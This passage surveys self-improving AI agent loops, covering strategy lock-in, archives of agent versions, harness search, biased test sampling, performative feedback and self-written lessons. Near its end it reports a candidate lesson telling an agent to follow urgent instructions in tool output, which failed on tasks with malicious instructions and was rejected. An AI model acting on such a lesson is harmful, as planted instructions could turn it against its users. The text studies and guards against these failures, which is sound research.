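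Starting with a habitual strategy can be sensible. In one run, Claude Code's fine-tuning raised a GSM8K score from 10% to 65% within four hours. Habit becomes a problem when an agent keeps the same strategy despite bad results. A greedy algorithm switches options once the current one's average result falls below the estimate for another. On AIME 2025, final scores stayed close to zero, yet even Claude Code changed strategy in only 10.6% of transitions. A greedy algorithm would switch this rarely only if its estimates for the alternatives were also close to zero.

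Agents may still have some reason to switch strategies rarely, since a new strategy takes hours to try and can fail. In the runs that switched algorithm, one agent roughly doubled its win rate on a writing benchmark, from about 8% to 16.7%, while another's score on a similar test fell from 0.539 to 0.478.

Longer tests protect against an unlucky first result but not against habit, because more tests of fine-tuned variants give an agent no information about reinforcement learning. Imposing a better first choice doesn't solve the problem either. When a human reviewer told the agent to spend most of its AIME budget on reinforcement learning, it complied and reached its best score early. It then kept adjusting the new strategy for the rest of the run but never matched that score.

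### Two systems built to change strategy

Two later systems try to prevent this by giving the choice of strategy to a separate part of the agent. In *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang et al., 2026), Worker agents each pursue one research direction, Reviewers check the Workers' claims against the original records, and a main agent, which runs no experiments, decides which directions to continue, split or change. All experiments go into a shared store that nobody can delete from, so a new direction can start from any earlier model.

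On PostTrainBench, the benchmark behind the 1,338 runs, RSI-Master averaged 54.49 with one base model, while the best rival system using the same underlying language model averaged 46.53. RSI-Master's average fell to 44.67 without the Reviewers and to 44.90 when the Workers took turns. Between hours 6 and 12, RSI-Master gained 6.35 points, Codex 4.35, Kimi Agent Swarm 2.42 and Claude Code 1.81.

These late gains don't prove that RSI-Master avoided lock-in. The curves show the best score so far, which can never fall, and a system with parallel Workers may make more attempts per hour at whatever strategy it is using. Du and colleagues found eleven occasions when a Reviewer's report changed the main agent's next step, but seven were in the first fifth of the run and only two in the last fifth. They acknowledge that the rivals' logs can't be used to compare how often each system changed direction.

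*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system in which a planning agent searches a library of more than 300 research papers before training starts and lists candidate methods for preparing data and training the model. In each round, the system picks an earlier experiment and changes one component, so that it can attribute any change in score to that component. The system changed its training objective or data source in 37.5% of transitions, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. It scored 39.02 overall, while Claude Code with the same language model scored 31.70.

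A high switch rate is not valuable in itself, since an agent that alternated between two bad strategies would have a rate of 100%. *TrainExplorer*'s rate may also partly reflect its design, because consecutive experiments can start from different earlier ones and so may differ in strategy even if each new edit is small. When the researchers removed the planning stage in tests on one base model, the score fell from 37.77 to 32.51. That shows the reading helped, but it may have done so by supplying better recipes rather than by making the agent more willing to switch.

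Its best score on AIME 2025 rose from 13.33% (four of 30 problems) after five hours to 33.33% (ten of 30) after ten, while Claude Code stopped improving at five hours. The system chose its final models by their evaluation scores during the search, which favours models that scored well by luck. Over three repeat evaluations of each final model, the average AIME score across the four base models was 11.39%.

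Good records seem to matter for any such search. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent fixed procedures for each stage of post-training, including logging every experiment and planning the next. Without the log and the planning step, the agent went from training a model to evaluating it 30 times instead of 111, and kept two improvements instead of seven.

### Keeping old versions as parents

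An archive keeps alternatives available by letting the loop edit versions other than the one in use. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts its archive with a single coding agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, and the parent writes a modified copy of itself. The system tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it works. The parent also stays in the archive, so the system can pick it again even if the copy is disappointing.

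In the original system, a fixed procedure written by people turns past results into instructions for what the agent should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make that procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. Their system, DGM-H, is more likely to pick a parent with a high score and less likely to pick one that already has many working children.

A simplified form of the rule weights each parent by its score divided by one plus its number of children. Suppose the archive holds three versions. The first scores 0.30 and has five children, the second scores 0.25 and has one, and the third scores 0.20 and has none. Their weights are 0.05, 0.125 and 0.20, so their chances of being the next parent are about 13%, 33% and 53%. The loop still sometimes picks the highest-scoring version, but it mostly edits versions with fewer children.

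Zhang and colleagues measured the archive's contribution by running DGM-H without it, so that each new version replaced the one before. They gave each method five runs of 100 rounds to improve at two tasks: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on test tasks that the loop had not used.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
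|---|---|---|
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Keeping only the latest version | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Archive, but with a fixed editing procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The first agent scored 0.0 on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of DGM-H's gain came from learning the right one. In the typical run without an archive, the agent never learned it. One bad edit can ruin a run like this. If each edit had a 5% chance of breaking the agent's ability to edit files, the chance of that ability surviving 100 rounds would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

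The version without an archive had no gate, so each new agent became the next parent whatever its score. The experiment therefore shows the danger of keeping only the latest version, but it doesn't show that an archive beats keeping only the best one. The last row of the table shows that an archive helped little when the procedure for editing agents could not improve. This fits the earlier point that a varied choice of parents doesn't make a proposer write varied edits.

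The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, guides its search by the results of a version's descendants (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*). Suppose version A solves 30 of 50 tasks and its four children together solve 100 of 200, while version B solves 27 of 50 and its children 124 of 200. On its own results, A leads B by 60% to 54%. With the children's results included, A's family has solved 52% of its tasks and B's about 60%, so the system would edit B's family next.

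The loop has to write and test several children before it can judge a parent by its descendants. Until then, it has only the parent's own score. One very good edit could also make an ordinary ancestor look promising.

### Recombining parts

When an archive stores only whole agents, it is hard to combine a good memory system from one version with a good error handler from another. *MESH-Harness* (Shang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) stores the parts separately instead. It divides a harness into slots for tasks such as retrieving information or recovering from failures, and a language model writes ten alternatives for each slot. Five slots would allow 100,000 combinations, far more than the 40 that the system can test.

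A bandit method chooses which combinations to test. The system turns a description of each part into a list of numbers and joins the lists into one, x, for the whole harness. From the scores so far, it fits a linear prediction x·θ. It then looks for a combination with a high value of

x·θ + α·√(xᵀA⁻¹x),

where A sums up which kinds of harness it has already tested, and α sets the strength of exploration. The square root is large for combinations unlike any tested before, so it works like the extra credit in UCB1. The full formula also favours rarely used parts and reduces the bonus for combinations that closely resemble earlier ones.

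To avoid scoring every combination, the system starts from the best harness so far, another strong one or a random one, and improves it one slot at a time. It runs the chosen harness on real tasks only after this search. After every five tests, a language model reads the records and writes a new part for each of two slots.

On a group of text tasks, the full method scored 56.33. It scored 51.70 without the uncertainty bonus (α = 0), 51.20 when the system never wrote new parts, and 48.80 with random combinations. Too much exploration can also hurt performance, since doubling α from its usual 0.8 lowered the score to 55.10. Each figure averages three tests of the same finished harness, not three separate searches, so luck in the search could explain some of the differences.

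Shang and colleagues also compared methods that keep different things, each with 40 tests of complete candidates.

| Method | What it keeps | Text | Maths | Coding | Science simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Harness Engineering | One working harness | 47.39 | 50.60 | 69.00 | 49.00 |
| DGM-H | Archive of whole agents | 42.78 | 53.00 | 72.00 | 52.20 |
| MESH-Harness | Pools of parts | 56.33 | 53.21 | 77.00 | 58.10 |

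The archive outperformed the single harness in three of the four areas but did clearly worse on text. The methods also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only modest evidence for keeping alternatives.

MESH-Harness has two weaknesses. Its prediction adds up a separate contribution from each slot, so it cannot represent the benefit of two parts that help only in combination. Each pool also has a fixed size, so a new part has to replace an old one. The system removes the part with the lowest average score and counts an untested part as zero, so it can discard an untested alternative while keeping one that has scored poorly.

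### An improvement that prevents later ones

The methods above keep alternatives because a good version may not lead to further improvements. Cai and colleagues show that this can happen even when every accepted change is a real improvement. They study a loop that keeps one current agent, which writes edits to its own harness. An edit qualifies if it raises overall success by at least λ through tasks the agent used to fail, and changes performance on the other tasks by at most δ on average. Reachability, P, is the probability that one attempt by the current agent produces a qualifying edit.

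With N independent attempts, the chance of adopting a qualifying edit is at most 1 − (1 − P)^N. If P is 5%, the chance after 20 attempts is at most 64%. If P is zero, more attempts don't help. Proposition 22 in the paper gives a case in which a successful first update reduces later reachability to zero.

Suppose a coding agent adds a rule to its prompt that forbids changes to any file outside the current task. The rule prevents some accidental damage, so the agent solves more tasks, and a gate that measures only task performance accepts it. But the agent's own harness is outside the current task, so the agent can no longer edit it.

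The proposition proves that such a case is possible, but not how common it is. It also shows the limits of a strict gate. Under the paper's assumptions, the gains from accepted updates add up with high probability, but that guarantee holds even if the loop never accepts another update. An archive makes recovery possible because it still contains the earlier agent, which could write a different edit. For that to work, the agent must be unable to change the code that chooses parents, as is the case in the main DGM-H experiments.

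A loop could also include checks for falling reachability. On a set of data-science programming problems, Cai and colleagues collected 96 attempted edits from each of three procedures and tested the valid ones on separate tasks. For each procedure, they estimated the share of attempts that met a target of λ = 5 points and δ = 50 points, and the estimates ranged from 26% to 39%. The 90% interval for the lowest estimate ran from 3% to 48%, so a test of this size would detect only the largest falls.

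### Does version control make every change reversible?

Software developers keep every version of their code and can restore any of them in seconds. If an agent's harness is just text and code, it can be restored the same way, so some of the losses from a premature commit are temporary. In the earlier example, where a 46% version replaces a 50% one, restoring the old version after 200 tasks limits the loss to about eight solved tasks.

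Someone or something has to notice a problem before the agent can be rolled back. Cai and colleagues report that MOSS, a system for agents in everyday use, restores the previous version if an update fails its health checks. Such checks can catch a crash but may miss a slight drop in performance. Even an obvious decline may not lead to a rollback. In the AIME runs where a reviewer had chosen reinforcement learning, most later training runs scored zero, yet the agent never went back to its best saved model.

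A repository also cannot restore a version that nobody has written, or the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The HumanEval agent had a reinforcement learning script on disk throughout, but storing the script gave no evidence of how well the method would work.

An agent also can't recover the time and money it has spent on a strategy. In the AIME run that Lim and colleagues restarted, the agent had 4 hours and 56 minutes of its ten hours left when they told it to switch from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, which then took about three and a half hours. If the agent had spent another hour and a half on fine-tuning, it could still have restored every earlier file, but it would not have had time to finish reinforcement learning.

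## Evidence that the agent's own choices make unrepresentative

An agent that keeps every old version can still choose the wrong one if it tests them on unrepresentative tasks. Many loops test mostly on tasks the agent has failed, because those show what needs fixing, and some skip tasks whose results look predictable. Both practices save money, but they make the evidence depend on the agent's earlier behaviour.

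### A learner that stops looking

Researchers know this problem from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* shows how much labelling a good choice can save, using the example of finding the point on a line where labels change from minus to plus. If every label fits this pattern, a program that repeatedly selects the middle of the remaining range needs about 20 labels, while random choice would need a million.

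When there are exceptions, the same approach can fail permanently. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) describes examples that lie in four groups along a line.

| Group, from left to right | Share of examples | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Minus |
| 2 | 5% | Plus |
| 3 | 5% | Minus in the left half, plus in the right half |
| 4 | 45% | Plus |

The learner must pick a threshold and label everything to its left as minus and everything to its right as plus. The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It mislabels only the left half of group 3, which is 2.5% of all examples.

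The learner starts with a few random labelled examples, then always requests the label of the example closest to its current threshold. If it starts with ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that they all come from the two large groups. In that case, the first threshold falls in group 3, near the middle of the line, and so does every example the learner asks about later. The threshold eventually settles at the exact point in group 3 where the labels change. It mislabels all of group 2 there, so the error is 5%, twice the minimum. More labels don't help, because the learner never requests any from group 2.

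This is lock-in, as in the bandit examples, except that the learner has stopped testing a group of examples instead of a version. Dasgupta describes one remedy, in which the learner keeps every threshold that is still plausible and asks about any example those thresholds would classify differently. Thresholds on either side of group 2 are plausible at the start, so the learner asks about that group. An agent can't list every plausible harness, but it can control how likely it is to sample each task.

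### Weights that correct the sample

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, make the choice of examples partly random. When example t arrives, the learner calculates a probability p(t) of asking for its label, which is higher for more informative examples. If it asks, the example gets a weight of 1/p(t). After T examples, the estimated loss of a rule h is

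(1/T) × Σ (Q(t)/p(t)) × (loss of h on example t),

where Q(t) is 1 if the learner asked for the label and 0 otherwise. An example with a probability of 0.1 enters the sum one time in ten and then counts ten times, so on average it counts once.

If the learner in the four-group example asks about each example with probability at least 0.1, it will ask on average about at least five of the roughly 50 group 2 examples in the next 1,000. The weights make these count as about 50, so the learner can detect that its threshold mislabels 5% of examples.

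Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true losses if the probabilities stay above some minimum, p_min. For a finite set of rules H, the largest error in any estimate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(√2/p_min) × √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/T).

Lowering the minimum from 0.5 to 0.1 makes this bound five times as wide, and narrowing it again takes 25 times as many examples.

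A development set is usually a fixed pool of N tasks, from which the loop picks M without repeats. Weights of 1/p alone are then wrong, because each pick changes the pool for the next one. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive two estimators for this situation. Let q(m) be the probability with which the learner made its m-th pick, given the earlier ones, and L(m) the loss on that example. Their plain unbiased risk estimator, PURE, is the average over all M picks of

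a(m) = L(m)/(N·q(m)) + (L(1) + … + L(m − 1))/N.

The second term adds up the losses already observed, and the first estimates the total for the rest of the pool, so each a(m) is unbiased. But PURE gives early picks more weight than late ones. With ten random picks from a pool of 100, the first pick has a weight of 1.09 and the last has 0.91.

The levelled version, LURE, corrects this imbalance. It is the average of v(m)·L(m), where

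v(m) = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)·q(m)) − 1).

Suppose ten examples are picked from 100. If every pick is random, every weight is exactly 1. If the first example picked had a 0.05 probability of being chosen, five times the random rate, its weight is 0.27. If its probability was a fifth of the random rate, its weight is 4.64.

Both estimators require every example to have some chance of selection. If the learner can never pick some examples, the estimate leaves out their contribution to the average loss. Farquhar and colleagues suggest avoiding this by occasionally picking an example at random.

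### Why the bias can help a neural network

Correcting the bias gives a better estimate of the loss, but not always a better model. Farquhar and colleagues trained several models on actively chosen examples, with and without the corrective weights. The weights improved a linear regression but slightly worsened a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, even though they removed the bias from its loss estimates.

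This happened because two errors partly cancelled out. The network was overparameterised, meaning it was flexible enough to fit the quirks of its few training examples, so its training loss underestimated its loss on new ones. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which raises the training loss. In the digit experiment the two effects were similar in size, so removing the error from active learning left the error from overfitting uncorrected. A straight line can't overfit much, so the correction could do little harm in the regression.

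This benefit applies only to training. There is no overfitting to offset when a finished model is being measured, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights in that case. A self-improvement loop is similarly divided between the proposer, which learns from traces, and the gate, which measures the result. The digit experiment is only weak evidence about language models that rewrite prompts, but it suggests that a biased sample matters less for the proposer than for the gate.

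### An edit that helps failed tasks and hurts the rest

Cai and colleagues provide a way to work out how much a gate can be misled if it looks mainly at failures. They split the effect of an edit into two parts. Let ψ(t) be the probability that the incumbent fails task t, and Z its overall failure rate. The average over failed tasks weights each task by ψ(t), and the average over retained tasks, meaning those the agent already solves, weights it by 1 − ψ(t). A task that the agent solves on some runs and fails on others counts partly in both. The change in overall success is then

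Z × (average change on failed tasks) + (1 − Z) × (average change on retained tasks).

Suppose 80% of an agent's tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and an edit has the following effects.

| Tasks | Incumbent's success rate | Success rate after the edit | Share of the incumbent's failures | Share of its successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 88% | 20% | 95% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 80% | 5% |

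The edit gains 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 7 = 14.6 points when weighted by failures, but loses 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 20 = 5.65 points on retained tasks. The incumbent fails on 20% of tasks, so the overall change is 0.2 × 14.6 − 0.8 × 5.65 = −1.6 points, and success falls from 80% to 78.4%.

This happens more easily with better agents. At a failure rate of 20%, there are four times as many retained tasks as failed ones, so an average loss of 3.65 points on the retained tasks cancels the gain of 14.6 points on the failed ones. At a failure rate of 50%, the loss would have to be 14.6 points.

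The edit looks even better if the loop doesn't rerun the incumbent on the tasks it failed, because the incumbent's score on them is then counted as zero. The incumbent would solve 35% of these tasks on a second attempt and the candidate solves 49.6%, so only 14.6 points of the apparent 49.6-point gain come from the edit.

A loop can recover the true figure by rerunning some successes as well. Suppose the incumbent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 200. The loop reruns both versions on all 200 failures and on a random tenth of the 800 successes, and gives each of the 80 sampled successes a weight of 10. The expected result is (200 × 14.6 − 800 × 5.65)/1,000 = −1.6 points, the same as for all tasks.

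This takes 280 tasks per version instead of 1,000, but if all runs are independent, the estimate's standard error is about 3.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the full set. The weights remove the bias, but a single test of this size would often miss a loss of 1.6 points.

Weights can't make up for tasks that the loop never samples. Suppose the loop reruns only failures, and each task's failure rate is known, so each can be weighted by 1/ψ(t). This also works if every easy task fails 5% of the time. But suppose the incumbent always solves three quarters of the easy tasks and solves the rest 80% of the time, and the edit lowers both rates by 7 points. The tasks it always solves are 60% of the total, and they never enter the sample. The weighted estimate covers only the other tasks, so averaged over the whole pool it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.2 × 7 = +2.6 points. The missing tasks contribute −4.2 points,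 so the true change is still −1.6.

Cai and colleagues therefore propose the Two-Gate rule, which checks failed and retained tasks separately. But even an accurate average can hide a large drop on a small group of tasks. If a rule limits the average change on retained tasks to 5 points, a group that makes up a tenth of those tasks could still lose 50 points.

A sample also goes out of date as the agent changes. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) examines whether examples chosen for one classifier can train another. They argue that no selection works for every classifier, because active learning always takes fewer examples from some regions, and a classifier that depends on those regions would learn more from a random sample. Weighting the examples only partly solves this, because one example with a weight of ten contains less detail than ten examples.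 In one of their experiments, single outliers with large weights often distorted the second classifier. Similarly, tasks that the first version of an agent failed may be poor tests of its fifth version. Cai and colleagues require fresh reference data after each commit.

### Choosing test tasks as the agent changes

Running every candidate on every development task is expensive, and many of those runs reveal little. Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026), in *Task-CoEvolve*, found that in two settings more than 70% of tasks were ones that either no version or almost every version had solved. Their method favours tasks with mixed results. If earlier versions solved a task in a fraction p of n attempts, its sampling weight is

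max(p(1 − p), ℓ) + λ/√n,

where ℓ is a small constant for tasks that no version has solved and zero for all others, and λ sets the size of a bonus for tasks with few attempts. The product p(1 − p) is largest for tasks solved half the time. The bonus shrinks as attempts accumulate but never reaches zero, so every task keeps some chance of selection.

The method then corrects for its own choices, using the probability π that each task enters the sample. For text classification, it takes a weighted average of the candidate's results, with weights of 1/π. For the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, it starts from past success rates and adds a weighted correction. If x is the candidate's result on a task and N is the number of tasks, the estimated score is

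(average of p over all N tasks) + (1/N) × Σ (x − p)/π, with the sum running over the sampled tasks.

The choice of formula matters a great deal in small samples. When Miyai and colleagues used the weighted average on Terminal-Bench, one candidate solved one of three tasks and received an estimated score of 85.9%, because the task it solved had such a low π that it carried that share of the total weight.

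The table compares the method with Meta-Harness, a search system that tests every candidate on all the development tasks, and with two simpler ways of using 20% of those tasks.

| Tasks used for each candidate | Text classification | Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (Meta-Harness) | 48.6% | 62.9% | 42.7% |
| The same random 20% every time | 47.2% | 55.1% | 39.3% |
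| A new random 20% each time | 48.2% | 59.6% | 37.1% |
| Task-CoEvolve's 20% | 49.3% | 61.8% | 41.6% |

The text scores come from separate test tasks and are averages over three searches. Task-CoEvolve beat full testing by 0.7 points, which is about the size of the variation between searches, so its main benefit is similar quality with a fifth of the test runs. It beat a fixed sample by 2.1 points, of which 1.0 came from drawing new tasks each time, 0.6 from correcting the scores and 0.5 from favouring tasks with mixed results. The Terminal-Bench scores come from the same 89 tasks that guided the search, so they show only how well each method did on its development set.

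To check the corrected scores, Miyai and colleagues also took all 60 candidates from a search and reran them on every text task. When the estimates used 20% of the tasks, their rank correlation with the true scores was 0.62, and the candidate the method chose was actually 12th best. With 7% of the tasks, or two or three from each of three datasets, the correlation was only 0.13, so correcting for bias does little for a sample that small.

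The method is weakest on tasks the agent already solves, which is where the edit in the worked example caused harm. These tasks have a p(1 − p) of zero and no minimum weight, so they are rarely sampled. If such a task has a 5% chance of selection, a candidate that breaks it will usually go undetected. When the task is selected, that one failure lowers the estimated score on 89 tasks by about 22 points.

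*GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) selects tasks for the proposer instead of the gate. It builds on GEPA, in which a language model reads failed attempts and rewrites the agent's prompt. A Curator, also a language model, reads the history of each training task and decides whether to run it again. It may skip tasks that the agent solves reliably, that are graded inconsistently, or that fail for reasons no prompt can fix, such as a broken web page. It can also give the proposer an earlier successful attempt to compare with a new failure.

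Yu and colleagues tested whether bad tasks do harm. When GEPA trained on a mix of fixable and easy tasks, the agent eventually solved nearly all the fixable ones. When they replaced the easy tasks with impossible or inconsistently graded ones, the agent never solved more than 12 of the 16 fixable tasks.

The system doesn't correct for the Curator's choices, which would be hard to do because a language model's judgement has no known sampling probability. Instead, the Curator reconsiders skipped tasks on every pass through the training set, and the system chooses the final prompt by its score on a separate validation set. The Curator's bias therefore affects what the proposer learns from, but not the validation tasks. The Curator could still wrongly dismiss a whole type of failure as unfixable, and the proposer would then never learn to fix it.

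On separate test tasks from four websites, the Curator raised average success from 78.7% to 82.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the proposer, and from 79.5% to 84.5% with Claude Opus 5. At roughly equal cost, it beat GEPA on seven of eight test sets. Task selection accounts for only part of the improvement. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, GEPA scored 38.0%. The score rose to 46.9% with task selection alone, 46.8% with earlier successes alone, and 58.7% with both. A fixed rule that skipped tasks after three successes or three failures in a row reached 48.6%, so choosing tasks there didn't require a language model.

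### When the agent changes the tasks it receives

Weights assume that the tasks themselves stay the same whichever version the agent uses. But users may bring harder problems to an agent that seems capable, and a coding agent's patches become part of the code it later has to fix. *Performative Prediction* (2020) provides a theory for models that affect their own future data in this way. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arrives while model θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on D(θ). One simple way to update the model is to retrain it repeatedly on whatever now arrives:

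next θ = the model with the lowest expected loss on D(current θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

For example, suppose an agent repeatedly sets its step limit to the average number of steps its tasks need. Users send longer tasks when the limit is higher, so a limit of θ raises the average to 10 + εθ. If ε is 0.5 and the first limit is 10, the next limits are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20. If ε is 1.5, the next limits are 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and they keep growing.

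In general, repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

ε caps how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, β caps how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have. When the curvature is strong, a small shift in the data moves the best model only slightly. In the example, choosing the average minimises squared error, for which γ and β can both equal 1, so the limits settle if ε is below 1.

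A stable point may still be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which stable points are arbitrarily far from optimal, and one in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. The agent that hands back database bugs could also reach a poor stable point. If users stop sending it such bugs, it will fix 60% of everything it receives, and its new tasks will contain no evidence that the rule was a mistake.

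*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the theory to language models whose updates change their own future training data. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) points out that even a fixed, independent test can select the wrong update if deployment changes the conditions the agent works in. Suppose a candidate fixes 82 of 100 benchmark bugs and the incumbent fixes 80, but the candidate writes messier patches. After months of working on code it has patched itself, the candidate might fix only 75% of new bugs, while the incumbent would still fix 80%. A benchmark that resets the code before each task would favour the candidate.

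An agent's success rate can fall after an update that improved it, if users start sending it harder requests. Suppose 20% of requests are complex, and an update raises success on those from 40% to 50% while success on simple ones stays at 90%. Overall success rises from 80% to 82%. If complex requests then grow to 40% of the total, overall success falls to 74%, but the old version would have managed only 70% on the same requests.

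Cai and colleagues assume in their main guarantees that the mix of tasks doesn't depend on the agent. They also derive a correction for when it does, but using it requires setting an upper limit on the size of the shift before deploying the new version. Replacing even 3% of tasks can change average success by up to 3 percentage points, enough to cancel a 2-point gain.

### Why prompt edits rarely meet the conditions

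The retraining theorem assumes that small changes to a model have small effects on the data. Prompts and code have no natural measure of distance that would ensure this. Deleting the word "not" from an instruction changes three letters but can reverse what the agent does, and users may respond just as sharply. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) therefore estimates the effect of harness edits from deployment results rather than from their size.

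The loss doesn't fit the theorem either. Strong convexity requires a single best model, with losses that rise steadily in every direction away from it. But many differently worded prompts can work equally well, and a program between two others may not run. The theorem also assumes that each update finds the best model for the current data, whereas a proposer writes a few candidates and may miss much better ones. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions on the loss and the data fails.

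There may be no stable point to find when data respond abruptly to changes in the model, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such a case. Suppose an agent that screens email has two prompts, each good at catching a different kind of scam. Whichever prompt the agent uses, scammers switch to the kind it is worse at catching. Each change of prompt looks justified by the latest evidence but makes that evidence out of date, so the loop keeps changing prompts forever.

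Sengupta notes that a theorem's guarantee no longer holds when its assumptions are broken, but that this doesn't prove the loop will fail. Sengupta leaves open which guarantees survive when an agent generates its own data. A direct way to test whether a candidate changes the tasks users send is to give it to a random half of them and compare the tasks each half sends afterwards. This works only if the two groups don't share the code or data that the agent changes.

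## Lessons written from a few of the agent's own attempts

A language model can use feedback on its work to revise its answer or to write a lesson for later tasks. A revision affects only the current task, but a stored lesson can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Suppose an agent fails to book a return flight because it left the return date blank. Filling in the date fixes that booking, but if the agent stores the rule "always fill in a return date", the rule will also apply when a customer wants a one-way ticket.

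### Revising one answer

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, tested how well a model can revise its own answers without outside help. The same model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the gain averaged about 20 percentage points but varied widely. In conversation, GPT-4's revised replies beat its first replies in 74.6% of comparisons. The share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, while its accuracy on maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

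The models often couldn't tell that their maths was wrong. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was "everything looks good". When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in maths rose to more than 5 points. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse.

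Revising answers can do net harm when most are already right, just as an edit can help failed tasks but hurt the rest. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, then corrects 30% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones, its accuracy falls to 78%. If an outside check identifies the wrong answers, the model can revise only those, and accuracy rises to 86%.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent that fails a task writes a short explanation of what went wrong and reads it before trying the same task again. It keeps at most three of these notes and doesn't carry them over to other tasks.

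In one test, GPT-4 answered 100 questions about passages from Wikipedia, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 80% after it used notes on its failed attempts to try those questions again. Agents that retried without notes never solved a question they had failed at first, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. But the agent could not replace a right answer with a wrong one, because it retried only the questions that a grader with the correct answers had marked wrong, and agents in everyday use rarely have such a grader.

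For programming tasks, the agent wrote its own tests instead. On HumanEval, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%, but on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The quality of the tests seems to explain the difference. Programs that passed all the agent's tests were still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the notes separately, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust.

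| Method | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 30 |
| Notes without tests | 26 |
| Tests without notes | 30 |
| Notes and tests | 34 |

Without tests, the agent couldn't detect when a program was already correct and kept editing it. Differences of four problems could be due to chance, but the pattern matches what Huang and colleagues found. Different sources of feedback explain much of the apparent conflict between these early studies. Gains were large where the model could identify what was missing from its own text, or where something outside the model checked the result.

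Researchers still disagree about whether newer models judge their own reasoning better. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) contradicts Huang and colleagues, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in models' self-correction. Experiments from 2026 provide better evidence on stored lessons, where mistakes last longer.

### Lessons that apply too widely

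Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, examined what happens when an agent stores a lesson after every task. The agent summarised each finished task in a free-form rule or reminder, and the researchers added this to its memory. They then compared the agent with and without the lesson on four groups of tasks. For the rule about return dates, the groups might look like this:

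| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| The original task and slight variations | The same return booking with a different passenger |
| Tasks that need the same behaviour | A return booking on another airline |
| Tasks that look similar but need different behaviour | A one-way booking |
| Tasks the agent could already solve | Changing a seat |

Lessons often helped on tasks that needed the same behaviour and did harm on tasks that looked similar but needed different behaviour. Broad lessons did more harm than those with explicit conditions, on these similar-looking tasks and on tasks the agent could already solve. Errors accumulated as the agent stored more lessons, especially when the researchers kept every lesson that improved performance on the task it came from. Repeating that task is therefore a poor way to decide whether to store a lesson.

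Many harmful lessons were sound rules stated too broadly. When the researchers added a condition that excluded the cases where they failed, these lessons kept much of their benefit and did less harm. But the researchers tested the narrower lessons on the same tasks that had exposed the problem, so the repairs probably look more successful than they would be on new tasks.

These results led Tang and colleagues to develop falsification-gated self-evolution, a method that tries to disprove each lesson before storing it. The agent must state when the lesson applies, what to do, what effect to expect and how to check for it. It then uses the lesson temporarily on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 lookalike tasks chosen to show whether its scope is too wide, and 16 tasks the agent can already solve. The gate accepts the lesson if it raises the average score on the first 8 by at least 3 points, fails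 on no more than 5% of the lookalikes, and lowers the score on the already solved tasks by no more than 1 point. If a narrower condition could separate the failures from the successes, the agent may rewrite and retest the lesson once.

One agent's lesson was to edit the existing calendar entry whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised scores on similar tasks by 10.4 points but failed on 3 of the 16 lookalikes, such as requests to create a second event. The agent narrowed the lesson to cases where exactly one event matched and the user wanted to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6 points, the failures disappeared, and the lesson passed the gate.

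Another lesson was that the agent should follow urgent instructions in a tool's output. It helped on several tasks but failed on 5 of the 16 lookalikes, some of which contained malicious instructions. No simple condition separated the good cases from the bad, so the gate rejected the lesson.

In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. A gate that tested only whether lessons helped on similar tasks would have accepted another 101, which failed on 23% of the lookalikes on average.

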